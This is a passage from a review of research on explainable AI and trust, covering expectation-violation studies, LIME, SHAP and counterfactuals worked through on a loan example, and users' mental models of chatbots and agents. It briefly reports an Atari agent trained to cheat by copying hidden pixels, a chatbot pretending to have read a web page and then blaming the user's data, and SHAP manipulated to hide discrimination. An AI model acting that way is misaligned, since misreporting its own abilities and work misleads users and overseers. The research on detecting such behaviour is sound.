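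The experiments also measured different things, since the main analysis of the E-meter concerned perceived accuracy and not trust. A trial with 155 computer science students suggests how much this can matter. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, a language model, graded students' descriptions of short programs. Half the students first read, among other things, that the grader had been developed with real student answers, judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords, and was about as accurate as a human. With each question, they also saw how accurate the grader had been on past answers.

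These students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 in the group without the information, which is unsurprising given what the statement told them. But they were no more willing to let the grader mark them in a test. That willingness is much closer to trust than an accuracy rating is, and the E-meter results don't show whether highlighting would have changed it. Orgill and colleagues did not separate out students who got an unexpected grade, so their trial can't show whether information helps after a surprise.

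### Tests that assign the surprise

Neither of the two original experiments controlled who was surprised. Learners who overrate their own essays may differ from other learners in many ways, including how they react to statistics. Sun, Liao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026) by assigning the surprise at random. Their 227 participants, all single, answered questions on a fictitious dating site. They read that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then saw two, five or ten. Participants got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none.

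Detailed explanations raised trust when the site found more or fewer matches than the five it had promised. When it found exactly five, brief explanations worked better. This experiment is the closest recent test of the theory, and it supports the general idea that surprised people have more use for information. It also extends the idea to good surprises, which Kizilcec had too few cases to study. The result for good surprises is less certain, though, because *To explain or not?*, Penn State's own account of the experiment, says a simple explanation was enough when the site found ten matches.

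More detail helped people with too few matches, while the fullest information did worst in the grading experiment. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a longer description of an algorithm is quite different from a list of the grades that one's classmates gave. If the dating site had shown people which strangers the algorithm had ruled out and why, the result might have been worse.

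Studies closer to the original setting give mixed results. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, gave students either a general explanation of an essay-scoring system or a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected trust, but the difference between students' expected and actual grades affected it strongly. Kizilcec also found no effect on average trust, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Still, the 2023 results suggest that explanations affect trust less than the disappointment they are supposed to repair. However, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that students trusted a language model's essay scores more when they learned about the mechanism used to explain those scores.

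FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2025 replication of a related experiment as mixed. The experiment concerned automated government and other official decisions, not surprise specifically. In the replication, explanations raised trust again, but simply having access to information about the algorithm also mattered, which it had not in the original.

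### What happens after the first reaction

Most of these experiments measure trust once, shortly after the surprise. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured it repeatedly. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through the game. The robot told half the players "I'm busy" and told the other half that it had to help someone leave the building first. Thirty seconds later it was available again, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

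Players rated their trust from 1 to 10. Before the refusal, both groups were at about 8. Right after it, trust dropped to 4.26 without a reason and 4.74 with one, so the explanation did almost nothing to reduce the initial drop. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.21 without a reason and 7.89 with one. Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed most of the benefit. The grading experiment could have missed a later benefit in the same way, since learners rated the system on the page that gave them their grade.

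A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, makes the benefit look smaller. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the group given no reason and by 5.79 in the group given one. These drops are so similar that they are poor evidence of a difference between the groups, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. The robot also had an unusually good excuse. An equally clear explanation that it preferred to finish its patrol might have reduced trust further.

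Reviews of research on trust repair suggest that the content of the explanation and the system's later behaviour both matter. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that detailed, specific explanations of a robot's failure restore trust better than generic acknowledgements. But according to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), no apology, promise, denial or explanation fully restores a robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated failures. Showing that the system has improved can do so, and can even leave trust higher than it was at the start.

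### When trust should stay low

Whether an explanation should restore trust depends on whether the surprised person was right to be suspicious. In the grading experiment, suspicious learners may well have been wrong. Earlier research had found that adjusting for graders' bias and reliability made peer grades about 30% more accurate, so an explanation that reconciled learners to the adjusted grade probably helped them. But the explanation only asserted that the adjustment worked, and it would have sounded just as reassuring if the algorithm had been bad.

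The E-meter was poor at judging emotions, so the effects of explanation on trust seem backwards. Some users lost confidence when they saw that it treated "not thrilled" as happy, and they had learned something true and important about it. Others excused the program's misreading of their emotions and became more positive because they could see where its mistakes came from. Understanding an error is useful if it lets a person predict the next one, but that is a reason to use the program more carefully, and not obviously a reason to think it more accurate.

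Springer and Whittaker warn designers that showing how a highly accurate system works may lower users' opinion of it, because users fix on the few errors, while showing how an inaccurate system works may raise their opinion. A company that cared only about its ratings would therefore explain only its inaccurate systems. They add that users must notice errors when the consequences are serious, and that designers should correct users' false ideas about a system.

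*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people maintain justified suspicion. The 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each, and then gave their own score. The algorithm scored three applicants accurately and rated the other three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected each score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, in ways that participants could have spotted by comparing it with the CV. For example, a fluent English speaker might appear to lose points for English.

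Participants found the wrong scores less expected than the accurate ones, trusted the algorithm less after seeing them, and moved their own ratings further from them. Statistically, expectation violation accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because participants rated how expected each score was and then how much they trusted the algorithm, and a person who thinks a score is wrong will naturally give low answers to both. Hunsicker and colleagues also moved expectation violation to the centre of their model after registering their original plan.

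The charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising, but participants who had them felt they understood the algorithm better and stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who had no explanation. Even so, the two groups reported almost the same trust in the algorithm after a wrong score.

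## How is a single decision explained?

Many methods for explaining a single decision score how far each feature pushed the result up or down, much as the bar charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment did. The main alternative, a counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the case that would have led to a different decision.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that she won't repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.40. She has a low income and has missed payments on an earlier loan. The model puts her risk at 0.70, so the bank refuses her. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model uses only these two features:

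| Low income | Missed payments | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.20 | Approved |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Approved |
| No | Yes | 0.50 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | Refused |

Someone who could see this table would hardly need an explanation. But a real credit model may have dozens of features, and nobody could read a table of every combination. Explanation methods instead run the model on invented applicants who resemble the real one.

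### A simple model near the decision

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply close to one case. LIME finds a simple model that imitates the complicated one in that neighbourhood:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand. In a text these are words, in a photo they are patches of similar pixels, and for the refused applicant they are her low income and her missed payments.
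2. Create many variants of the case by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, so that variants close to the original case count for more.
5. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. Its weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

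*ξ*(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*<sub>*x*</sub>) + *Ω*(*g*) ].

Here *x* is the case and *f* is the model that made the decision. *G* is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, and *g* is one of them. The function *π*<sub>*x*</sub> measures how close a variant is to *x*. The local error, *L*, measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and *Ω*(*g*) is the complexity of *g*. "Argmin" means choosing the *g* with the lowest sum of *L* and *Ω*(*g*), and *ξ*(*x*), the explanation of *x*, is the *g* chosen.

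When *g* is a weighted sum, the local error is

*L* = Σ *π*<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *z* is a variant, *z*′ is the same variant written as ones and zeros for the parts that are present or absent, and the sum runs over all the variants. Closeness is *π*<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²), where *D* is a measure of distance and *σ* sets how quickly a variant's influence fades as it gets further away. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the complexity term very simple. It is zero as long as *g* uses no more than *K* parts and infinite if it uses more, so *K* is just the maximum length of the explanation.

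For the refused applicant there are only four possible variants, including the original. Suppose each appears once, and the weight is 1 for the original, 0.5 for a variant with one problem removed and 0.25 for the variant with both removed. The best imitation is then

risk ≈ 0.16 + 0.17 × (low income) + 0.37 × (missed payments).

If *K* were 1, LIME would mention only the missed payments. The weights also depend on *σ*. With a smaller *σ*, so that the variants count for 0.1 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, the low income gets 0.19 and the missed payments get 0.39. The weights change little here because the model is nearly a weighted sum. With a more irregular model, the choice of neighbourhood could change which feature comes first.

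The coloured words in Springer and Whittaker's E-meter showed the program's own weights, but LIME's weights come from an imitation of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the imitation by using LIME on models simple enough for them to know which features mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. They also acknowledge that if a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is in all of them. And if a model is very irregular even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it.

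### Dividing the risk between the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP applies this idea to predictions by treating the features as the players and the difference between the prediction and a baseline as the payoff. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls SHAP one of the most widely used explanation algorithms.

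The applicant's risk is 0.50 above that of someone with neither problem. To divide this between her two problems, start from the baseline of 0.20 and add them one at a time, in both possible orders:

| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

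So low income contributes 0.15 and the missed payments contribute 0.35, and the two add up to exactly 0.50. With *n* features, the value for feature *i* is

*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *S* is any group of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. Ten features have more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the values or takes shortcuts.

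Low income alone adds 0.10 and missed payments alone add 0.30, but together they add 0.50. The method splits the extra 0.10 equally between them, so it attributes 0.15 to low income. This is a fair way to divide the total, but it hides a difference the applicant might want to know about. Low income adds 0.10 for a person with a clean record and 0.20 for a person with missed payments, so 0.15 is not correct for either. Günther and colleagues note that such interactions limit what anyone can infer from SHAP values.

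"Known" also needs a definition, because most models can't run if a value such as income is left blank. SHAP software typically fills the gap with values from other people and averages the model's outputs. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the explanation then partly depends on how the model scores them.

### What would have changed the answer

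A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In symbols, it is the case *x*′ that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 0.40,

where *d* measures the size of the change and 0.40 is the bank's limit. Without the missed payments, the applicant's risk would be 0.30 and the bank would approve the loan. A higher income alone would leave her at 0.50, which is still a refusal. The explanation is therefore "You would have got the loan if you had not missed any payments", and her income doesn't appear in it, although its Shapley value is 0.15. There is no contradiction, because the Shapley values explain why her risk is so much higher than 0.20 and the counterfactual explains why it isn't below 0.40.

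Miller argues that people's questions usually have this contrastive form. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. The applicant presumably wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her. But suppose her sister also missed payments, and the model estimated her sister's risk at 0.50. If the applicant asks why her own risk is higher, the answer is her income. Feature scores also involve a comparison, but the software sets it. Here it compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem, which isn't a comparison she asked for.

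The "smallest" change depends on who has to make it. One person could earn more by taking extra shifts, while another has small children and would find it easier to cut spending. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants chose between possible ways to reverse a refused credit application. 80.2% of the time, they chose changes based on the weights each person gave to different features over changes that minimised plain numerical distance. Some changes are impossible for anyone. The applicant can't make the payments she missed in the past, so her counterfactual explains the refusal but is of little use as a plan.

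Even a change that a person can make may not reverse the decision. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her that she needs $14,000. She decides to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would do no harm and that being two years older makes no difference. She may also assume that people like her would get the same advice. With some models, all three assumptions are wrong. A counterfactual guarantees the result only for the exact values it describes, and the decision may change back if she saves a little more or gets a year older. She can't tell from the explanation whether her bank uses such a model.

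As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card", which adds a statement of how far the advice can be trusted. They made a sample card for a model trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount is fine too, provided that she doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would have guessed. They have not yet shown that applicants understand the cards or act on them sensibly.

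### Early tests on bad models

Some of the best-known evidence that local explanations affect trust comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. To teach it to tell wolves from huskies, they used 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

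Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photos with the algorithm's answers. It was right about eight and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had mattered, and answered the same questions.

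Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Trust rightly fell because the students understood the model better, a case the running hypothesis leaves out.

The test had no comparison group, though, and students who answer the same question twice may guess that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. The students also knew enough about machine learning to see why snow was a problem. Most importantly, the test didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would lower trust in good models too.

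In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to decide whether a text was about Christianity or atheism. One learned from newsgroup posts with many irrelevant clues. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the examples, almost always in posts about atheism. This classifier got 94.0% right on more posts from the same source but only 57.3% on ordinary web pages. The other learned from posts with many such clues removed, and it got 88.6% right on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone relying on the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two side by side, and most picked the better one. They were choosing the more sensible of two models, which is easier than deciding whether a single model is good enough to use.

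*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test on "agents", which here are programs that play old video games, not language models. It explains the agents' moves with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The method blurs one small area of the screen and measures how much the agent's preferences between moves change. It repeats this across the whole screen and colours each area by its effect.

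They trained one agent to cheat. Every frame it saw included a few extra pixels that encoded the move a strong player would make, and it learned to copy them. A second agent saw random values in those pixels and had to learn the game. Both played at least as well as people do, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. They then asked 31 students which of the two had the more robust strategy in *Breakout*, a game of knocking down bricks with a ball:

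| | Cheating agent | Honest agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The maps led more students to pick the honest agent, although about two in five still didn't. The students were asked about robustness and didn't have to depend on either agent, so the result is evidence about their judgement and only indirectly about trust.

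The maps also helped the researchers correct a mistake of their own. Their *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they reasonably thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The saliency map showed that while the agent was setting up the shot, its choice of move depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed routine that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way.

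### An early test on a good model

In 2019, Papenmeier and colleagues tested what happens when the explained model is good. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), they had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, and then label the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. The analysis covers 286 people in nine groups. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw only the classifier's answer. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. Everyone then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, with these averages on a five-point scale:

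| Classifier accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most for trust, and explanations never raised stated trust. For the best classifier, even faithful explanations lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do and are disappointed by words picked out by statistics, much as some E-meter users were disappointed by the coloured words.

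People behaved quite differently. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, people did this in 6% of the possible cases without an explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with faithful explanations. The researchers treat this as a sign of trust, and it does show that people accepted more of the classifier's answers, but the answers counted here were all wrong. Switches from a wrong label to the classifier's right one rose much less, from 26% without an explanation to 32% with a faithful one.

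If these figures are right, accurate explanations of a very good classifier made people say they trusted it less and led them to accept more of its mistakes. The evidence for the second effect is weak. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to be misled, and each group had only about 30 people. The researchers call the measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

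The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so anyone who noticed could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. It was exactly as predictable as the best classifier, but people rated it much less predictable, with or without explanations. They seem to have judged predictability by how often the classifier agreed with them.

### Unstable and unfaithful explanations

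All these tests assume that the explanation is a fixed fact about the decision, which it often isn't. LIME picks its variants at random, so two runs on the same refusal can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Taking more samples would reduce the uncertainty from this source.

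Some instability comes from the model itself. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied image classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool them. This usually gives cleaner saliency maps, with the colour concentrated on fewer pixels, but they found that it could also make the maps less stable. A map might change noticeably while the prediction stayed the same and the scores behind it hardly moved. On a set of clothing pictures, adversarial training raised their measure of this instability from 11.03 to 13.12, and an extra smoothing step inside the network lowered it to 11.77. So a map can look more convincing and be less reliable. For the bank, the equivalent would be refusing two applicants with almost identical files but giving them different reasons.

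An explanation can be the same every time and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the model. Papenmeier and colleagues measured faithfulness by cutting each tweet down to its four highlighted words and running the best classifier again. It gave its original answer 98% of the time when the highlights were faithful and 74% of the time when they were random, but people's stated trust in it was 2.7 with either kind. People did notice the difference when the classifier was right only 76% of the time, perhaps because its mistakes gave them a reason to look at the words more carefully.

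Someone can also make an explanation unfaithful on purpose. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP. A dishonest lender could exploit the invented applicants by building a model that recognises their unrealistic combinations of features and treats them fairly, while discriminating against real people. The explanation would then describe the fair behaviour. Günther and colleagues also report that, even when nobody is dishonest, feature scores are informative only for models that are simple enough, and that you can't tell from the scores whether a model is.

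### What newer experiments found

The tests from 2016 to 2019 compared one kind of explanation with no explanation or a fake one. More recent experiments compare several kinds, and feature scores have not done well in them.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanations and another saw feature scores. A third saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative, and a fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For the refused loan, an interval counterfactual might be that any balance above $14,000 would have led to approval, as long as the income stayed between $45,000 and $60,000.

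In the final part of the experiment, people chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI's significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Feature scores and single counterfactuals made no detectable difference. The extra reliance was probably justified, because people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. However, the advantage of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house. The differences between the kinds of explanation were also not significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that intervals are better than single counterfactuals.

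The result still fits Günther and colleagues' argument, since an interval shows people how much can change before the answer does. But the interval didn't help them predict the AI's estimates for new houses, which bears on whether people generalise correctly from explanations of single cases.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 participants to act as the bank and decide which loan applications to approve. The researchers expected feature scores to make these decisions more accurate than other kinds of help, but found no significant effect. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores, but when the AI was right, they relied on it more with counterfactuals. This comes from an analysis the researchers added after testing their main hypotheses, so it needs to be replicated.

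Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct advice. Their accuracy figures may instead show that counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice, which is the harder part of appropriate trust. If the statistical model's main coefficient describes the loans that the AI got wrong, as is usual in this kind of analysis, counterfactuals improved decisions mostly on those loans and made almost no difference on the others. The clearest effect in the experiment came from the AI's displayed confidence rather than from explanations. When that confidence was high, people relied on the AI much more and found the task less demanding.

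*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a more positive result. In a loan-approval game, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with feature scores and 4.22 when people could question the system about its decisions. But the game had 15 players across four conditions, so one or two unusually trusting people could have produced most of the difference. Some players were also more accepting of a deliberately bad model when they could interpret its reasoning. If a larger experiment confirms this, it would be a reason for caution about interactive explanations, because the main virtue of the explanations in the husky test was that they made people less accepting of a bad model.

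The husky and Atari tests probably worked because anyone who understood the explanation could see at once that the model relied on the wrong thing, such as snow to identify a wolf. A loan officer who reads that a low income contributed 0.15 to an applicant's risk can't spot a fault as easily, because a low income is a plausible reason whether the model has weighted it well or badly. This would explain why feature scores can expose a model that relies on something absurd but do little to help people judge ordinary decisions. It would also mean that an applicant who gets a plausible reason learns very little about whether the refusal was correct.

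### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The article doesn't prescribe LIME, Shapley values or any other method. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a refused loan is a typical case. It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right yet. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the rules for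 this group of high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. The timeline gives no separate date for Article 86.

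## How do people form a general theory of how a system behaves?

An applicant who is told why a bank's system refused her learns about one decision. To predict the next one, she needs a mental model of how the system generally behaves. Google PAIR's *Mental Models* gives the example of a cyclist, who already knows something about steering a motorcycle. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, a good mental model helps a user predict a system and recognise its limits, and experience, instructions and explanations all shape that model. Most people probably begin with experience, because nobody has explained the system to them or they haven't read the explanation.

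### Working it out from experience

Before chatbots, researchers studied people's theories about social media feeds. Facebook's algorithm selects which posts each person sees, but only 38% of people knew this in 2012, according to notes on a talk by one of the researchers in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017). Those who knew had "folk theories", informal explanations of what they saw. One was that the feed depended on what they liked and clicked.

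*First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw other ways of displaying the algorithm's output. The interviews revealed ten folk theories, some of them unexpected. For *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then used a second sample to group the metaphors into underlying theories. People acted on their theories, for example when deciding what to post and who would see it.

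With chatbots, a wrong theory can last a long time because the replies seem to confirm it. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied logs from a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The service could only exchange text, and it couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations. Among 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, they found 450 in which a user made a request that assumed an ability the service lacked. In 221 of these, the user expected it to read a web page or another online source.

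The assistant explicitly admitted that it couldn't do something in only about a quarter of those 221 conversations. Some users who were told this pasted in the text themselves. In other conversations, the assistant replied as if it had read the page. One user linked to a weather dataset and got a program that referred to columns the file didn't have. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to check the data. In another conversation, about a well-known dataset of *Titanic* passengers, the assistant got the column names right, presumably because it had seen them in training. Anyone who tested their theory on the *Titanic* data would have concluded that the assistant could read files online.

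O'Brien and colleagues counted requests, and some users may have asked for things without believing the system could do them. Whether a belief is wrong also depends on the product and the date, since many later assistants can search the web. Someone who formed a theory from using one chatbot in 2023 may overestimate or underestimate what the next one can do.

People's theories also cover where their data goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to start booking a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, using fake personal details, and to draw the path their information took. They had four theories about Gemini:

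| Theory of Gemini's role | People | Did their view of Google carry over to Gemini? |
|---|---|---|
| It handles the booking itself and passes data to Google | 4 | No |
| It is a window onto Google, which handles the booking | 4 | Yes |
| It is the same thing as Google | 4 | Yes |
| It deals directly with the booking service | 9 | Google did not appear in the drawing |

The same theory could lead to opposite decisions. Among people who saw Gemini and Google as one thing, one man refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's privacy record, while one woman was fairly relaxed about it because she already knew the company.

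With ChatGPT, all 21 people held the last theory and left out OpenAI, even though it runs ChatGPT and handles the data. They also trusted ChatGPT more and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the theory's simplicity, though the booking service was Expedia, whose fame may also have increased trust. If Wang and colleagues are right, part of the extra trust came from a mistake about who handles the data.

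A theory also determines how people interpret strange behaviour. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* cites research in which people with a background in computing treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and became afraid of AI in general. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants interpreted flattering replies as deliberate attempts to persuade them. Such theories affected whether people blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

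### Theories about agents

A common theory among experienced users is that an agent follows instructions literally and misses their intent. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. Participants gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI detailed steps, background material and orders to stop and check in, because they expected it to misjudge priorities and, as one put it, "just steamroll right ahead".

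Nobody ran these instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the detail would have helped. But *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes an agent mistake that fits the theory. Some newcomers typed only the first step of a task, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep the agent from going wrong. The newcomers generally wrote prompts without knowing what the agent would do, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". They learned mostly by trial and error, and what they learned was incomplete and applied only to the task they had tried.

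Longer experience doesn't seem to make people good at telling agents apart. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents each supplied a recording of one of their own sessions and predicted how they would rank three agents on it. They then read replays of part of the session, in which a simulated version of the user worked with each agent, and ranked the agents without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 16 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted.

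Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would have produced a different ranking about 13 times out of 16. Ten people changed their first choice, compared with about 11 expected from guessing, so their mental models were roughly useless for this purpose. However, the agents may have been so similar that any ranking was nearly arbitrary, and each replay lasted at most three turns. Fifteen participants agreed that the replays had taught them something about the agents, and 11 planned to choose models by task in future.

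Developers can also change the system to fit users' theories of it. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users had conflicting models of a conversational question-answering program, and that the accuracy of their models affected how well they did. When the researchers adapted the program's behaviour to match what users expected, conversations became more efficient and more successful. This would be harder with a coding agent, because behaviour that one user expects and finds convenient could delete a file that another user wanted to keep.

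### Rules, tables and typical cases

A developer can give people a global explanation of a system so that they don't have to guess how it behaves. Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that people can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. A deep neural network needs a separate tool to describe it. The tool can analyse the features that matter across all cases, or select a few cases that represent the rest.

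For the bank's two-feature model, one global explanation is a rule: the bank refuses everyone who has missed payments and approves everyone else. This is correct for all four kinds of applicant. Another is a table of average effects. If half of all applicants have low incomes and half have missed payments, independently of each other, the table is:

| Feature | Average addition to the risk |
|---|---|
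| Low income | 0.15 |
| Missed payments | 0.35 |

Income never changes the decision at the present limit, but an applicant who saw only this table might think that earning more could get her the loan. Unlike the table, the rule would become wrong if the bank raised its limit from 0.40 to 0.60, because the bank would then start approving people who had missed payments but had a normal income, whose risk is 0.50.

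The averages also depend on who applies. If only one applicant in ten had missed payments, low income would add 0.11 on average, although the model would be the same. With dozens of features, no short rule is likely to fit every case. A rule that is right 95% of the time can still be useful, but people can't tell from the rule which cases it gets wrong.

LIME, which explains one decision with a simple imitation of the model, also has a method for choosing typical cases. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed it for people who have time to look at only a few explanations:

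1. Explain a large number of decisions one at a time, and put the feature weights in a table with a row for each case.
2. Work out the overall importance of each feature. For feature *j*, this is *I*<sub>*j*</sub> = √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*W*<sub>*ij*</sub>|), where *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> is its weight in case *i*.
3. Pick the case whose features have the highest total importance.
4. Keep adding the case that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, until the person's limit is reached.

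Suppose a fuller version of the bank's model has refused five people. Four of the refusals are based on missed payments, with a weight of 0.37, and low income, with a weight of 0.17. The fifth is based only on a short time in the job, with a weight of 0.30. A feature's importance is the square root of its total weight across the five cases, which gives 1.22 for missed payments, 0.82 for low income and 0.55 for a short time in the job. Someone with time for two cases would first see one of the four similar refusals, which covers two features with a combined importance of 2.04. They would then see the fifth, because another of the four would add no new features.

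A reader can learn from these two cases which features the model uses, but not that one kind of refusal is four times as common as the other. She still has to work out the general pattern herself.

### Showing an agent's most important moments

An agent makes a long series of decisions, and most of them are dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their solution is to summarize the agent's behavior, which they compare to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's best moments, except that the summary should also include failures. The agents in their study are programs that learned to play a version of *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it.

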